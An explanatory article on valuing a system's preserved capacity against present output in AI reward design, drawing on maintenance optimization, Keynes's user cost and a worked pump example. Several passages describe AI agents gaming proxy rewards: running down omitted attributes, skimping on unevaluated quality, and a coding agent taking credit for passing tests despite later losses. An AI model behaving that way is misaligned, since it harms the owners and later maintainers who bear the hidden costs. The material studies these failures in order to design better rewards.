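# Valuing preserved future capacity against present output in AI reward design

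## What does it mean for an agent to use up the system it operates?

Maintenance optimization is a branch of operations research, the mathematical study of how to run organizations and equipment well. It is used to decide when to run, inspect, repair and replace things that deteriorate. Reward design, in artificial intelligence, is the choice of the score that a learning agent tries to raise. Both apply when an agent operates something that wears out, such as a machine, a battery or a body of software. The agent can often raise today's output by using up some of the system's capacity to produce later. If the score counts only output, it does not include this loss of capacity.

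The trade-off between output and wear is familiar in industry. Drent, Drent and Arts (2023), in *Condition-Based Production for Stochastically Deteriorating Systems*, list machines that earn more but deteriorate faster when operators run them harder. Gearboxes in wind turbines wear faster at higher rotational speeds, cutting tools at higher cutting speeds, and gravity filters at waterworks at higher filtration rates. Slowing any of them down reduces revenue immediately, while the benefit, an avoided breakdown, comes later. For batteries, *Robust and learning-augmented algorithms for degradation-aware battery optimization* (2026) treats the need to weigh degradation against returns as well established.

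Something similar to mechanical wear seems to happen to software. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding assistant that edits files and runs commands, with 1,380 similar projects that did not. Adoption raised the number of lines added three- to fivefold in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from automatic code checks rose by 30 percent and code complexity by 41 percent. Both increases persisted, and the accumulated problems slowed later work. The comparison assumes that the two groups would otherwise have developed alike, and the projects adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, so the results reflect older tools. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) found that work also sped up, while complexity and warnings grew, in projects whose first AI tool was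 an autonomous agent.

When an agent uses up the system it operates, the loss often falls on someone else. Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, studied Microsoft's open-source projects around the 2021 preview of GitHub Copilot, an early code-completion tool. Occasional contributors made 43.5 percent more commits (recorded changes to the code). The core developers, who look after the whole project, reviewed 6.5 percent more code and made 19 percent fewer commits of their own. Counting only the occasional contributors' output would have made the tool look like a success. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, assumes the same separation of benefit and loss in an economic model, where a coding agent earns credit for passing a test today even if a later loss cuts the firm's income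 from the software.

### A pump, and the words for what happens to it

From here on, capacity means what a system can still produce, given its present condition. Wear is the loss of capacity caused by use. A machine that rusts unused in a shed loses capacity, but not through wear. Deferred repair is repair that is worth doing now but that somebody postpones. Leaving a scratched but serviceable machine alone doesn't count. An irreversible failure is a loss of capacity that no available repair or replacement can restore.

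Consider a pump that is good, worn or failed. Each week its operator chooses how to run it:

| Choice for the week | Output | Chance of moving one step down |
|---|---|---|
| Run gently | 10 | 0.05 |
| Run hard | 14 | 0.20 |
| Leave idle | 0 | 0 |

One step down takes a pump from good to worn, or from worn to failed. Overhauling a worn pump costs 50 and replacing a failed one costs 200, in the same units as output. Both jobs are instant and leave the owner with a good pump. A worn pump delivers as much as a good one, so a record of output alone does not show whether the pump is good or worn. Every step down is reversible, because the owner can always buy another pump for 200.

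Suppose nobody repairs the pump. Under gentle running it lasts 40 weeks on average, 20 in each of its two working conditions, and delivers 400 before it fails. Under hard running it lasts 10 weeks on average, 5 in each condition, and delivers 140. Hard running delivers 40 percent more per week but only about a third as much over the pump's life, and the 140 does not cover the price of a new pump.

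The pump is a small Markov decision process (MDP), a model of repeated choice in which the present state and action determine the reward and the odds of the next state. The state is the pump's condition, regardless of its history, so a pump that became worn yesterday faces the same odds as one that has been worn for a year. The reward is the number the agent collects each week, and the designer chooses what goes into it. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, such as "run gently while good, overhaul when worn". The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onward.

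Drent and colleagues use a more refined MDP, in which the operator can change speed at any moment and maintenance happens only on planned dates. In their numerical studies, policies that adjusted speed to the machine's condition earned 50 percent more profit on average than the best fixed speed.

A total over an endless future may be infinite, so many models discount. They multiply a reward that arrives *k* weeks from now by γ^*k*, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a unit of output a year away counts for about 0.59 today. With γ at 0.90 it counts for about 0.004. A designer can therefore put every repair bill into the reward and still get an agent that runs the pump into the ground, simply because the discount factor makes next year's bills vanish. (Some models skip discounting and compare policies by their average reward per week over the long run.)

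### Keynes's user cost

Economics has had a name for the missing quantity since 1936. John Maynard Keynes, in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money*, defined the user cost of a period's output as

*U* = (*G′* − *B′*) − (*G* − *A*₁).

Here *G* is the value of the firm's equipment, including stocks, at the end of the period, and *A*₁ is what the firm bought from other firms during the period. *G′* is what the equipment would have been worth if the firm had not used it and had spent the optimal sum, *B′*, on maintaining and improving it. The first bracket is the most value the firm could have carried forward, and the second is the value it did carry forward, net of purchases. If the firm bought nothing from other firms, *A*₁ is zero and user cost is (*G′* − *B′*) − *G*.

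The baseline is equipment that stands unused and receives optimal maintenance. Dropping either condition changes the answer. Suppose a machine is worth 100 on Monday. If it stood idle all week, it would be worth 99 on Friday with 2 spent on grease, or 94 without grease, because it would rust. The operator instead runs it all week, skips the grease and leaves it worth 90. User cost is (99 − 2) − 90 = 7. Measured against Monday's value, the loss is 10, which charges the operator for 3 that would have gone anyway. Measured against an idle, neglected machine, the loss is only 4, which leaves out the harm from skipping the grease. The second error matters more for agents, because it removes the penalty for neglecting maintenance.

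User cost excludes losses that the operator's choice of output does not control. Keynes called the expected ones, which come with time or normal obsolescence whether or not anyone runs the machine, "supplementary cost". He called unforeseen ones, such as those from an earthquake or a sudden change in market values, "windfall" losses. User cost can be negative when the firm has improved its own equipment, and under a reward designed the same way, an agent would earn credit for improving the system it operates.

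Keynes's account of user cost suggests a way to put a figure on *G′*. In an appendix, he called user cost "one of the links between the present and the future" and derived it by estimating the extra yield the equipment could give at some later date if it were not used now, then discounting that yield back to today. His simplest case is surplus copper. A ton that a factory uses today is not there tomorrow, so its user cost is the best price it could fetch at any future date, less interest and the cost of holding it until then. Keynes thought copper was only an extreme case of what happens whenever a firm produces with capital equipment. He complained that Alfred Marshall had mentioned "extra wear-and-tear of plant" without saying how to calculate it, and that A. C. Pigou had assumed it away as secondary. Keynes's own method did not catch on among economists. Ferguson (2013), in *Lectures on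 John Maynard Keynes' General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money*, notes that user cost once stirred some controversy among Keynesians and has since "virtually been forgotten".

The baseline for a good pump is easy to work out, because an idle week causes no wear and there is nothing to overhaul. The user cost of running the pump for a week is the difference in value between a good pump and a worn one, multiplied by 0.05 for a gentle week or 0.20 for a hard one. That difference depends on what the owner does with worn pumps, so it has to be calculated separately.

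### What happens to whatever the reward leaves out

An agent whose reward omits capacity generally won't leave that capacity alone, and *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows why. In the paper's model, a human cares about *L* attributes of the world and wants more of each. A constraint determines which states are feasible, and it tightens as any attribute rises, so all the attributes draw on shared resources. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The human gives a robot a proxy objective that depends on only *J* of the *L* attributes and rises with each of those. The robot then changes the world step by step to reach the highest proxy score it can.

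Their Theorem 1 is that if this process converges to a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor in that state. To prove this, suppose an omitted attribute, such as capacity, ended above its floor. The robot could give up a little capacity, which would loosen the constraint, and use the slack to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. This would increase the score, so the state was not final.

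Much depends on the assumptions that the proxy stays fixed, the robot optimizes it completely, and reducing any omitted attribute slightly always allows slightly more of a mentioned one. The process must also converge, which is not guaranteed. Even then, the authors concede that the result "may not even be suboptimal". For example, a machine due to be scrapped on Friday should have no capacity left by then.

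A second theorem gives conditions for harm. Roughly, optimizing the proxy eventually pushes the human's utility below any given level if going far enough in any direction leads to an infeasible or undesirable state, and if the minimum value of an omitted attribute is low enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommender whose designers measure advertising revenue and engagement quality but omit diversity and community well-being. True utility rises at first, then levels off and falls, so a short trial of such a system would look fine.

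The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, finds this second theorem too weak, because it guarantees harm only where floors are low, and too strong, because it excludes any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get. His example has two features, *x* and *y*, neither of which can fall below zero, under the constraint 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20, with true utility *x* + *y*. If *x* is output and *y* is capacity, the best feasible state has both at about 3.32, totaling 6.64. An agent that maximizes *x* alone drives *y* to zero and ends with about 4.25. That is a loss for an owner who started with 3 of each, but a small gain for one who started with 2 of each.

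Neth's replacement condition, Actual Balance, holds when some omitted feature is above its floor today and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than today's state. This seems a fair description of capacity for equipment that the owner means to keep using. The condition fails for equipment near the end of its life, when it may be right to wear the equipment out completely.

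Neth also points out that Theorem 1 concerns only the long run and gives no rates. An owner can't learn from it whether the damage takes a week or a decade. Maintenance models supply rates, such as the pump's 0.05 and 0.20.

The pump differs from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model in another way. Its capacity competes with present output but is also the source of later output. If nobody ever replaced the pump, an agent scored on total output over the pump's life would do better to run it gently, producing 400 instead of 140, even though the score didn't include capacity. Leaving capacity out causes harm when the score omits or underweights the later loss, because the task ends first, the discount factor shrinks the loss, or someone else pays for it. If the owner immediately replaces every failed pump and the agent's score counts only output, the agent's best policy is to run each pump hard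 forever and collect 14 a week.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reach a milder conclusion that may fit trained agents better. Their agent divides limited effort among several dimensions of quality and partly shares its designer's real aims. Under their assumptions, it puts too little effort into the dimensions that the evaluation misses, though not necessarily none. This suggests that an AI operator would do too little maintenance rather than strip the machine.

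One remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyze is to forbid the robot to change any omitted attribute. Any gain in the proxy is then a true gain, and some AI safety penalties for lost options start from a similar idea. But even running the pump gently carries a 0.05 chance of wear, so under a literal ban the agent would have to leave it idle and earn nothing. Some wear is worth accepting, so the reward has to include capacity, weighted against output.

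That rate has to be right, or nearly so. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that include every attribute the human cares about and are wrong only in how they trade one against another. Their restaurant agent has accurate data on both meals served and customer satisfaction, but with the wrong trade-off it can still sacrifice satisfaction completely for more meals. They prove that such proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them. Still, a designer who adds "condition of the pump" to the reward with a weight picked by feel has no guarantee of escaping the problem, so the weight has to come from what a step of wear will cost the owner.

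## How is wear turned into a price?

Maintenance researchers first took a machine's rate of aging as given and asked when to replace it, which is a simpler problem than how hard to run it. Under an age-replacement policy, the owner replaces an item when it fails or reaches a set age, whichever comes first. Barlow and Hunter (1960), in *Optimum Preventive Maintenance Policies*, found the best replacement age using renewal theory, the mathematics of processes that keep starting afresh. They maximized the share of time that equipment is working, and showed that the same solutions minimize cost when the terms are suitably reinterpreted. Barlow and Frank Proschan later covered renewal theory and age replacement in their textbook, *Mathematical Theory of Reliability*.

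### The cost of a cycle

Each replacement starts a new cycle with an item as good as new. Over a large number *N* of cycles, the total cost is about *N* times the expected cost of a cycle, and the total time is about *N* times its expected length. Dividing cost by time cancels the *N*s, so the long-run cost per week is the expected cost of a cycle divided by its expected length. This result, the renewal-reward theorem, requires the cycles to be independent and statistically alike.

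Suppose a drive belt is equally likely to break at any age up to 40 weeks. A planned change costs 20, and a break costs 100 because it stops the plant. An owner who waits for breaks pays 100 every 20 weeks on average, or 5 a week. If the owner instead changes the belt at 20 weeks, half the belts break first, so each belt costs 60 on average. Each lasts 15 weeks on average, because half reach 20 weeks and the others break at 10 on average. The cost is 60/15 = 4 a week. Changing the belt at 10 weeks would be too cautious, because the cost would rise to about 4.6 a week.

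In general, let *c* be the cost of a planned replacement, *K* the cost of a failure, and *S*(*a*) the probability that an item survives to age *a*. With planned replacement at age *T*, the long-run cost is

*C*(*T*) = [*K*(1 − *S*(*T*)) + *c* *S*(*T*)] / ∫₀^*T* *S*(*a*) d*a*.

The numerator is the expected cost of a cycle. The integral is the cycle's expected length, since the item is still running at age *a* with probability *S*(*a*).

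The formula is still in everyday use. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) applies it to computers in orbit. The best time to replace a computing unit in orbit often depends on how far its performance per watt has fallen behind newer hardware rather than on physical wear, so the paper includes in *c* the opportunity cost of running obsolete hardware.

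The division is easy to get wrong. Suppose two pumps each cost 200 to replace, and one lasts 10 weeks and the other 40. The owner has spent 400 over 50 weeks, which is 8 a week. Averaging the two pumps' separate rates, 20 and 5, wrongly gives 12.5. Koutas and Straub (2025), in *Leaf It to Renewal*, point out this mistake in some work on predictive maintenance. They also criticize studies that calculate the long-run rate from the predicted life of the monitored component alone. The rate has to come from the whole population of components, because the owner will be buying replacements from it for years.

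### When early replacement pays

Suppose an item has reached age *T* and the owner is deciding whether to wait a little longer. Its failure rate, *r*(*T*), is the chance per week that an item of that age fails. Waiting risks a failure, which would cost *K* − *c* more than a planned replacement. It also stretches the present cycle and so postpones all the later ones, and each week of postponement is worth the long-run average cost. The owner should wait as long as

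(*K* − *c*) *r*(*T*) < *C*(*T*)

and replace when the two sides are equal. For the belt at 20 weeks, the failure rate is 1/20 and the extra cost of a break is 80, so the left side is 4, the same as the average cost.

If a failure costs no more than planned work, the left side is never positive and the owner should wait for the failure. The same is true if the failure rate doesn't rise with age. Suppose belts of any age break at a rate of 1/20 a week. A 30-week-old belt is then as good as a new one, so changing it has no benefit. In the formula, *C*(*T*) becomes 4 + 1/*F*, where *F* is the probability of a break before the planned change. This is lowest when *F* is 1, which means never changing a working belt.

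Fox (1965), in *An Adaptive Age Replacement Policy*, says that age replacement makes sense when failures cost more than planned replacements and the failure rate is strictly increasing. Denardo and Fox (1966), in *Nonoptimality of Planned Replacement in Intervals of Decreasing Failure Rate*, proved that the best age for planned replacement never falls in a period when the failure rate is declining, whether or not the owner discounts future costs. Even a rising failure rate may not justify planned replacement, because if the rate levels off too early, the left side never reaches the average cost.

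The owner also has to know something about how the items fail. Fox cites a result that if the owner knows only an item's average life, the policy with the best worst case is to replace it only at failure. The owner can learn more from experience, but learns less from a planned replacement than from a failure, because a planned replacement shows only that the item would have lasted longer. In Fox's adaptive model, the owner weighs this lost information against the cost of a breakdown.

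Koutas and Straub turn the same comparison into a rule for equipment with sensors. At each decision point, a forecasting model gives a probability distribution for the component's remaining life. The rule is to replace the component now if the expected extra cost of a failure before the next decision point exceeds the long-run cost of the time gained by waiting, with a small correction for failures partway through the interval. The long-run cost rate itself depends on the rule, so they start with the rate for the best age-replacement policy without sensors. On a simulator and a standard engine dataset, the resulting rules performed about as well as policies tuned on failure data and were much less prone to overfitting.

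### The price of a worn pump

These models produce a replacement date. An agent that chooses every week between gentle and hard running also needs to know how much each choice costs in wear. The pump is simple enough to work this out in full, and renewal-reward reasoning gives the weekly earnings of each plan. A cycle runs from one good pump to the next:

| Plan | Average cycle, weeks | Output | Repair or replacement | Net earnings per week |
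|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run gently, overhaul when worn | 20 | 200 | 50 | 7.5 |
| Run gently until failure | 40 | 400 | 200 | 5 |
| Run hard, overhaul when worn | 5 | 70 | 50 | 4 |
| Run hard until failure | 10 | 140 | 200 | −6 |

Mixed plans do no better. If the owner waits for failure, running the pump gently while it is good and hard once it is worn earns 2.8 a week, and so does the reverse. The best plan is to run gently and overhaul as soon as the pump is worn.

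Overhauling early is worthwhile here even though a worn pump faces the same 0.05 chance of failure every week. A new pump has to become worn before it can fail, so it can't fail in its first week, and its overall failure rate rises with age. The owner can also see the pump's condition and doesn't need to infer it from age.

Suppose two owners both follow the best plan, but one has a good pump and the other has a worn one. The second owner pays 50 for an overhaul, and from then on the two have identical prospects. Relative value is how much more a system will earn over the long run in one condition than in another, so the value of a good pump relative to a worn one is 50.

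Another calculation gives the same number. A good pump stays good for another 20 weeks on average. In each of those weeks it produces 10, which is 2.5 above the long-run average of 7.5. Over 20 weeks, the extra output adds up to 50.

The wear charge for an action is the fall in relative value that the action is expected to cause. A gentle week has a 0.05 chance of causing a loss of 50, so the charge is 2.5. A hard week has a 0.20 chance, so the charge is 10. These charges are also the pump's user costs in Keynes's sense.

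| Week's choice for a good pump | Output | Wear charge | Output less charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run gently | 10 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Run hard | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| Leave idle | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hard running produces 4 more and causes 7.5 more in wear. An agent scored on output less the charge would therefore run gently.

The figures in the last column are not only a ranking. The best choice scores 7.5, exactly the long-run earnings of the best plan. This follows from the equation that defines relative value in a Markov decision process. Write *g* for the long-run earnings per week under the best plan and *h*(*s*) for the relative value of state *s*. Then

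*g* + *h*(*s*) = max over actions [weekly reward + expected *h*(next state)].

Moving *h*(*s*) to the right-hand side gives

*g* = max over actions [weekly reward − expected fall in *h*].

The second term in the brackets is the wear charge. With the right charges, an agent that looks only one week ahead makes the same choices as one that plans over an unlimited future. Repairs earn a credit instead of a charge. An overhaul raises the pump's relative value by 50, which covers the overhaul's cost.

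The charge for wear is hard to set because it and the owner's plan depend on each other. Policy iteration, a standard method, alternates between calculating the charge and improving the plan. Suppose the owner starts by running the pump gently until it fails, which earns an average of 5 a week. A good pump then has 20 more weeks ahead of it than a worn one, each worth 5 more than the average, so going from good to worn costs 100. An overhaul undoes that damage for only 50, so the owner should start overhauling. Average earnings then rise to 7.5 a week, and the cost of going from good to worn falls to 50. At these new prices no other action looks better, so the calculation stops.

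### Inferring the price from a manager's decisions

The pump's odds and costs are known because they are made up. A real owner often has years of maintenance records but no agreed figure for wear. If an experienced manager made the decisions, it may be possible to infer the costs that would make those decisions sensible.

Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, turned wear into a price using the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the city bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Zurcher supplied records for 162 buses from December 1974 to May 1985, including monthly odometer readings and the parts the workshop repaired or replaced. Rust estimated his model on 104 of the buses, with 8,156 monthly observations.

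The state in Rust's model is the mileage since the engine was last replaced, divided into 90 bands of 5,000 miles. Each month the manager either keeps the engine and pays operating costs that rise with mileage, or pays for a rebuilt engine, which resets the mileage to zero. The operating costs include the risk of a breakdown and the resulting loss of goodwill. In the simplest version, the best rule is to replace an engine only once it passes a certain mileage.

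Zurcher didn't follow such a rule, since the mileage at replacement ranged from 82,400 to 387,300. Rust therefore assumed that Zurcher also saw things the records omit, such as a shortage of workshop space or a driver's report that a bus was running well. The model treats these as random monthly costs, so it predicts a probability of replacement at each mileage. Rust chose the cost figures that made Zurcher's actual decisions most likely. The computer had to solve Zurcher's long-run problem again for each set of figures Rust tried.

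Replacing an engine in one of the newer buses cost $9,499. Rust's estimates imply that Zurcher expected monthly maintenance costs to rise by $3.75 for every 5,000 miles on the engine, so a bus with 300,000 miles on its engine cost $225 a month more to maintain than one with a fresh engine. For an older group of buses, bought in 1975, the increase was less than half that, at $1.70 per 5,000 miles. This difference apparently explains why Zurcher replaced the newer engines 57,600 miles sooner on average, even though they cost about 25 percent more to replace.

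Rust also tested whether Zurcher was looking ahead. He compared a myopic manager, with a discount factor of zero, to one with a monthly discount factor of 0.9999. The myopic manager would replace an engine only when this month's operating cost exceeded the cost of a replacement. The forward-looking model fitted better, with a *p*-value of 0.029 for the newer buses, 0.053 for the 1975 buses and below 0.001 for all of them together.

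A later replication with different software found an error in the original programs, which rounded mileage up instead of down. This distorted the recorded mileage in months with an engine replacement. Correcting it changed the likelihoods by about 1 percent and barely changed the test results, with *p*-values of 0.029, 0.052 and 0.0003. Rust's calculations therefore seem sound.

The records show less about foresight. Raising the cost of a new engine and lowering the discount factor both make a manager delay replacement, so the two effects are hard to separate in the records. Changing the discount factor from 0.9999 to 0.98 made almost no difference to the fit. If operating costs may follow any pattern, the forward-looking model loses its advantage, and Rust acknowledges that the data then cannot determine the discount factor.

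The case against myopia therefore rests partly on which costs are believable. Converting the myopic estimates for the newer buses into dollars in the same way gives an increase of about $126 a month for every 5,000 miles. A bus with 300,000 miles would then cost about $7,500 a month more to run than one with a fresh engine, and no manager would accept that for long when a new engine costs $9,499. This is a good argument, but it relies on knowledge of buses that isn't in the replacement records.

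Rust also needed outside knowledge to choose the shape of the cost curve. Several formulas fitted the data about equally well but made very different predictions beyond 300,000 miles, where there were few observations. Rust showed Zurcher the resulting replacement curves and asked which looked right. Zurcher picked the ones that level off at a 7 or 8 percent chance of replacement per month.

The method recovers the costs that a manager appears to act on, which may not be the true ones. An agent trained with prices inferred from a careless operator would learn the same carelessness. Inferred prices may also fail under other conditions. Rust's myopic and forward-looking models predict the same number of replacements at the actual price of engine parts, but different numbers when that price changes.

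Rust's model also has a limitation for pricing hard use, because it takes the miles driven each month as given. The company actually moved its older buses to charter work and quieter routes. Rust calls lighter use "an obvious substitute for more frequent maintenance" but left it out because modeling both together would have been much more complex. If an agent controls how hard a machine runs, the model has to include that choice.

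### What changes the price

The pump's figure of 50 depends partly on what repairs cost. If an overhaul cost 20, going from good to worn would also cost 20. Hard running would then earn 14 − 4 = 10 a week and gentle running 10 − 1 = 9, so the best plan would be to run hard. Gentle running becomes the better plan once an overhaul costs more than about 27. If an overhaul cost more than 100, the owner would do better to let worn pumps fail, and the cost of going from good to worn would stay at 100 however expensive overhauls became.

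The price of wear also depends on how the owner will treat the pump afterwards. The price of 100 that came up during policy iteration is correct if the owner will never overhaul the pump. The wear charges are then 5 for a gentle week and 20 for a hard one, double the charges under good maintenance. So a designer can't calculate the charge from an engineering manual. Two identical pumps, run identically this week, can carry different charges because their owners have different maintenance habits.

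Capacity is worth something only if somebody will use it, so the cost of wear depends on future demand. Suppose the owner needs the pump for a fixed number of weeks and will then scrap it for nothing. With one week to go, a good pump and a worn pump are each worth 14, so wear from good to worn costs nothing. With two weeks to go, a good pump is worth 28 and a worn one 25.2, because the worn one may fail before the final week, so the same wear costs 2.8. It costs about 30 with ten weeks to go and the full 50 with seventeen or more. With nine weeks or fewer left, the best plan is to run a good pump hard.

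If a lasting rise in demand instead doubled the value of every unit of output, the step would still cost 50, the price of an overhaul. Gentle running would earn 20 − 2.5 = 17.5 a week and hard running 28 − 10 = 18, so the owner should run the pump hard. The price of wear stays the same only because an overhaul is instant and always available. An owner who couldn't get a repair crew during a busy season might well value a good pump at more than 50 above a worn one.

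The discount rate affects both the price and the plan. Under Fox's version of the age-replacement rule, the owner waits until the expected extra cost of failure equals the interest saved by putting off this replacement and all later ones, so a higher interest rate means longer waits. For the pump, a weekly discount factor of 0.99 leaves the step at 50 and the best plan unchanged. At 0.90, the step falls to about 25. The best plan is then to run a good pump hard, run a worn one gently, never overhaul, and abandon the pump when it fails, because a new one would be worth 94 to the owner but costs 200.

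## What does it cost to put off a repair?

A wear charge prices damage as it happens. Once the pump is worn, its owner must also choose each week whether to pay for the overhaul now or leave it until later. The price of deferral is the value of repairing now minus the value of waiting one period and then acting well. Waiting loses money if this price is positive, and the repair should wait if it is negative.

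Suppose the owner of a worn pump runs it gently for one more week before overhauling it. The worn pump earns 10 that week, but an overhauled pump would earn 7.5, net of its own wear. The worn pump also has a 0.05 chance of failing, in which case the owner has to pay 200 for a new pump instead of 50 for an overhaul. This adds an expected cost of 0.05 × 150 = 7.5. Waiting therefore costs 7.5 + 7.5 − 10 = 5.

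| The worn pump's extra week | Output | Net earnings of an overhauled pump | Expected extra cost of failure | Price of deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run gently | 10 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 5 |
| Leave idle | 0 | 7.5 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Run hard | 14 | 7.5 | 30 | 23.5 |

Leaving the pump idle removes the risk but gives up more output than the risk is worth. An owner who has to wait a week for a crew should therefore keep running the pump gently.

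The loss recurs for as long as the pump stays worn. If the pump is run gently, the loss is about 19 over four weeks and 40 over ten. An owner who lets this pump fail and then returns to the best plan loses 100 in total.

The words "then acting well" matter because, after waiting, the owner can look again and wait some more. Koutas and Straub (2026), in *Branching out*, extend their rule for replacing a component now or later to machines with several components. One version of the rule ignores the option to keep waiting and assumes that the owner will certainly replace any component that survives the first wait. It therefore undervalues waiting and tends to lead to parts being replaced too early. This makes no difference for the pump, because an overhaul will be the best choice next week too.

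### When waiting is the better choice

Part of a repair bill often covers getting to the machine, such as crew travel or the hire of special equipment. Suppose that 20 of the pump's 50 pays for bringing a crew to the site, and that a crew is already coming next week for another job. If the pump survives until then, the overhaul will cost only 30. The expected saving is 19 and deferral costs 5, so the owner should wait. Waiting is still just worthwhile if the visit is three weeks away, with an expected saving of about 17 against a loss of 14, but not if it is four weeks away.

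In *Maintenance optimization of a two-component system with mixed observability*, Zhang, Castro and Gamiz (2026) include the cost of putting off a repair in a model of a bearing and a gear. Each maintenance visit has a set-up cost of 10, a new bearing costs 30 and a new gear costs 100. Replacing the bearing alone therefore costs 40, but replacing it along with the gear adds only 30. They prove that when the owner is replacing the gear, there is a threshold of bearing wear above which replacing both is better. The threshold does not depend on what the owner believed about the old gear's condition, because that gear is being replaced either way.

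Replacing the two parts together saves a set-up cost. It also avoids running the gear with a degraded bearing, which raises the gear's chance of failing in each period from 0.2 to 0.3. Zhang and colleagues do not vary the set-up cost in their tests, so their results don't separate the two effects.

Koutas and Straub vary the set-up cost in simulations of systems that stop when any one component fails. When set-up was cheap, all the rules they tried cost about the same. When set-up cost eight times as much as replacing a component, their best rule for a two-component system cost up to 35 percent less than the benchmarks. One benchmark treated each component separately, but the other already considered joint replacement, so the 35 percent doesn't measure the savings from grouping alone.

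Some planners penalize delay directly. *Low-Data Predictive Maintenance of Railway Station Doors and Elevators* (2026) combines a set-up cost for each group visit with a penalty that grows while an overdue job waits. It treats these figures as engineering judgments, not statistical estimates. Judging by the pump example, such a penalty should equal what a repaired machine would earn, plus the added risk of failure, minus what the unrepaired machine produces in the meantime.

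If crews are scarce, the owner also has to decide which machine to repair first. Suppose a crew can do one job this week and another next week. Leaving a failed pump for a week costs 7.5, because the pump earns nothing, while leaving a worn pump running gently costs 5, so the crew should replace the failed pump first. But if the worn pump has to run hard, leaving it costs 23.5, and the crew should overhaul it first.

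Tian and Shone (2026), in *Dynamic Repair and Maintenance of Heterogeneous Machines Dispersed on a Network*, describe a case in which one repairer looks after two machines that deteriorate equally fast. One has failed and the other is worn, and each completed repair improves a machine by one step. Under the best plan, the repairer goes to the worn machine, even if he is already at the failed one and could repair it slightly faster. The failed machine cannot get any worse, and one repair would only bring it back to worn. The paper measures savings relative to never repairing anything, and by that measure time on the worn machine is worth 5 and time on the failed one is worth 2.75.

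Waiting can also be right near the end of a machine's service. If the owner will scrap the pump for nothing in 17 weeks, putting off the overhaul for a week costs only about 1.4. With 16 weeks left, the overhaul would add less than its price of 50, so the owner should never do it. If the overhaul cost more than 100, it wouldn't be worth doing however long the pump stayed in use.

### Repairs that restore output but not condition

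So far every repair has left the owner with a good pump, but many real repairs only get a machine running again. Lindqvist (2006), in *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems*, distinguishes perfect repair, which makes a system as good as new, from minimal repair, which returns it to its condition just before it failed, so that its failure rate is the same as if it had never broken down. In practice, a minimal repair usually means fixing or replacing a minor part.

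*Some results for repairable systems with general repair* (Kijima, 1989) uses a virtual age to describe repairs between perfect and minimal. A machine with a virtual age of 10 weeks behaves like a new machine that has run for 10 weeks without failing. A restoration factor between 0 (a perfect repair) and 1 (a minimal repair) gives the share of age that remains after a repair. Despite the factor's name, a higher value means that the repair restores less.

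The drive belt is equally likely to break at any age up to 40 weeks. If it breaks at 20 weeks, a new belt has a failure rate of 1/40 a week. A splice that counts as a minimal repair leaves the virtual age at 20 weeks and the failure rate at 1/20. A repair with a factor of 0.5 lowers the virtual age to 10 weeks and the failure rate to 1/30. The plant runs equally well right after all three repairs, so the owner can't tell from output which one was done.

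Kijima gives two versions of the model. Let *X*ₙ be the running time before the *n*th failure, *A*ₙ the restoration factor of the repair that follows, and *V*ₙ the virtual age after it. Then

Model I: *V*ₙ = *V*ₙ₋₁ + *A*ₙ*X*ₙ

Model II: *V*ₙ = *A*ₙ(*V*ₙ₋₁ + *X*ₙ).

In Model I a repair can undo only the aging since the last repair, while in Model II it can undo older aging too. With a factor of 0.5 and a failure every 10 weeks, Model I gives virtual ages of 5, 10 and 15 weeks after the first three repairs, and the age keeps rising. Model II gives 5, 7.5 and 8.75 weeks, and the age after a repair never passes 10. An owner who assumes Model II when Model I is true will keep repairing a machine that is due for replacement.

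A repair can also leave a machine in worse condition than before it failed. *G1-Renewal Process as Repairable System Model* (2010) describes this case with a restoration factor above 1. The factor is hard to estimate because, as Lindqvist notes, exact information about the type of repair is rarely available. Virtual age also doesn't help with a machine whose failure rate stays constant.

The pump's condition already determines its odds of failure, so it doesn't need a virtual age, but its owner can still patch it. Suppose a worn pump stops because a seal has split, and a new seal costs 5. With the new seal, the pump delivers 10 a week again and still has a 0.05 chance of failing. If an overhaul crew is coming in a week, fitting the seal and running the pump gently costs 10, made up of 5 for the seal and 5 for the deferral, while leaving the pump stopped costs 7.5. An agent rewarded only for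 output would fit the seal anyway.

*Installation Maintenance* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes a delayed repair at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota. The parking area for the base's B-52 bombers is more than 30 years past its expected life, and by September 2024 the base had replaced only about a third of it. Officials estimate that the base has spent about $3.5 million repairing damage to the old surface, which staff also have to inspect often for debris that could harm aircraft.

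### What official backlogs measure

US federal agencies publish estimates of the maintenance they have put off. The Treasury Department (2026) defines the figure as the estimated cost of bringing government property to an acceptable condition, excluding expanding it or adapting it to new needs. Agencies may choose among three ways to measure it. The National Academies explain that the accounting rules also let each agency's managers determine the condition rating, so a manager could lower the reported estimate by accepting buildings in worse condition.

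GAO reports that the combined repair backlog for the Defense Department and federal civilian buildings grew from $171 billion in fiscal year 2017 to $370 billion in 2024. It also reports that the Defense Department's own backlog rose from $137 billion in 2020 to an estimated $285 billion in 2025. The 2025 figure is about 11 percent of the $2.6 trillion value of the department's facilities.

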